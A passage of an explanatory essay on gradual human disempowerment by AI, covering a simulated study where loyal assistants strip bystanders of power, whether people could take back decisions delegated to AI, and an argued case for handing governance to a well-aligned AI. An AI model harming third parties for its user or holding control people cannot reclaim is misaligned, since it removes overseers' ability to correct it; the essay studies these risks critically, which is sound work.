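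Assistants with compatible aims might coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Under one proposal, the government would give every citizen an equally powerful representative, and the representatives would all debate in a kind of giant parliament. This might work, but it relies on a government that wants citizens to have power, and the original concern was that a government might have no reason to keep wanting that.

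An assistant can also harm people other than its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simple simulated worlds containing an assistant, its user and a bystander. When a capable assistant worked out its user's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost power to act in 96 per cent of the worlds. When the assistant instead tried to increase its user's ability to influence what happened, the figure fell to 27 per cent. These worlds are far simpler than a society, so the percentages can't be applied to one. But the results show that an assistant can be perfectly loyal to its user and still leave other people worse off, and that the risk depends heavily on the exact aim its designers give it.

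### Resistance and recovery

Earlier technologies shifted power too. Factory owners in the early nineteenth century could do much as they liked with their workers, but unions, wider voting rights and factory laws later limited them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedbacks that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow or reverse the trend.

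Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, adds that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. Similarly, people who expected AI to take away their influence might turn against it long before it could do so. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from it as well as from the technology.

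He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. But opposition can fail, and the workers who won factory laws could stop the factories, an advantage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The economist Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the harm AI could do is the cultural devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous societies, a case where recovery largely failed. He recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions to prevent such harm from AI. Colonisers used a great deal of violence, however, so colonialism is weak evidence about how a nonviolent decline would go.

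How much power people keep also depends on how complete the automation is. If machines still need a few thousand engineers to keep the electricity grid running, those engineers could stop the whole economy, even if their wages were a tiny part of it. The mechanism therefore requires AI to replace nearly all essential work, though people could still do other work. This seriously limits the argument, but the engineers would hold that power rather than the public, and they might use it only for themselves.

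*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. They could if the problems became obvious while people still had enough influence to act, but the early steps, such as letting AI draft a regulation, look harmless and save money.

### Could people take the decisions back?

People might gladly hand over decisions, but relying on others is different from losing control. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Most voters can't check the Bank's reasoning and don't want to, but Parliament can take the power back by passing a law, and economists could advise it on what to do next. This delegation would become a loss of control if Parliament could no longer take the power back, even if the Bank went on setting rates very well.

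This test shouldn't require people to get their way immediately. A majority of citizens today can't make a company shut a data centre next week, because courts and property law prevent it, but they can elect people who change the law. Depending on a technology doesn't fail the test by itself either, since people can change how they make electricity even though they can't do without it. People keep control if they can find out that something has gone wrong, agree to change it and carry out the change without more hardship than they can bear.

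A single city office shows how they could lose this ability. Suppose a city has 200 staff who decide who qualifies for housing benefit. An AI makes fewer mistakes and decides in seconds, so the city keeps only 20 staff to hear appeals. The appeals are slow and usually fail, and a later council saves money by letting a second AI hear them. Ten years later, nobody working for the city has ever judged a claim. Residents can still elect a council that promises to put people back in charge, but it would have to train them from nothing while thousands of families waited for their rent. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, expects this to happen widely, as institutions come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people can no longer contest decisions. This is a prediction, and the city could avoid it by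 keeping some staff in practice, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. But it would have to keep paying people for work the AI could do better, even when money was short. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* agrees with Sahoo that people's abilities decline as they delegate more, but disagrees about when the decline begins, which matters because an earlier start would leave people less time to respond.

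Individuals face a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that deferring to an AI disempowers people only when it leaves them with a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, severe risks of this kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they are still deciding for themselves. Someone whose beliefs an assistant has distorted may see no reason to stop using it, even if they are free to.

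*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern much better. Such an AI might even give people more effective control, by getting them results they want and can't achieve alone. This is a fair case for delegating a great deal, but a weaker one for delegating permanently, since people would have to be right about the AI's values when they handed over control. They would also have to choose correctly for their descendants, who might want something else. If the AI is as good as its supporters hope, letting people take decisions back should do little harm, because they would seldom want to.
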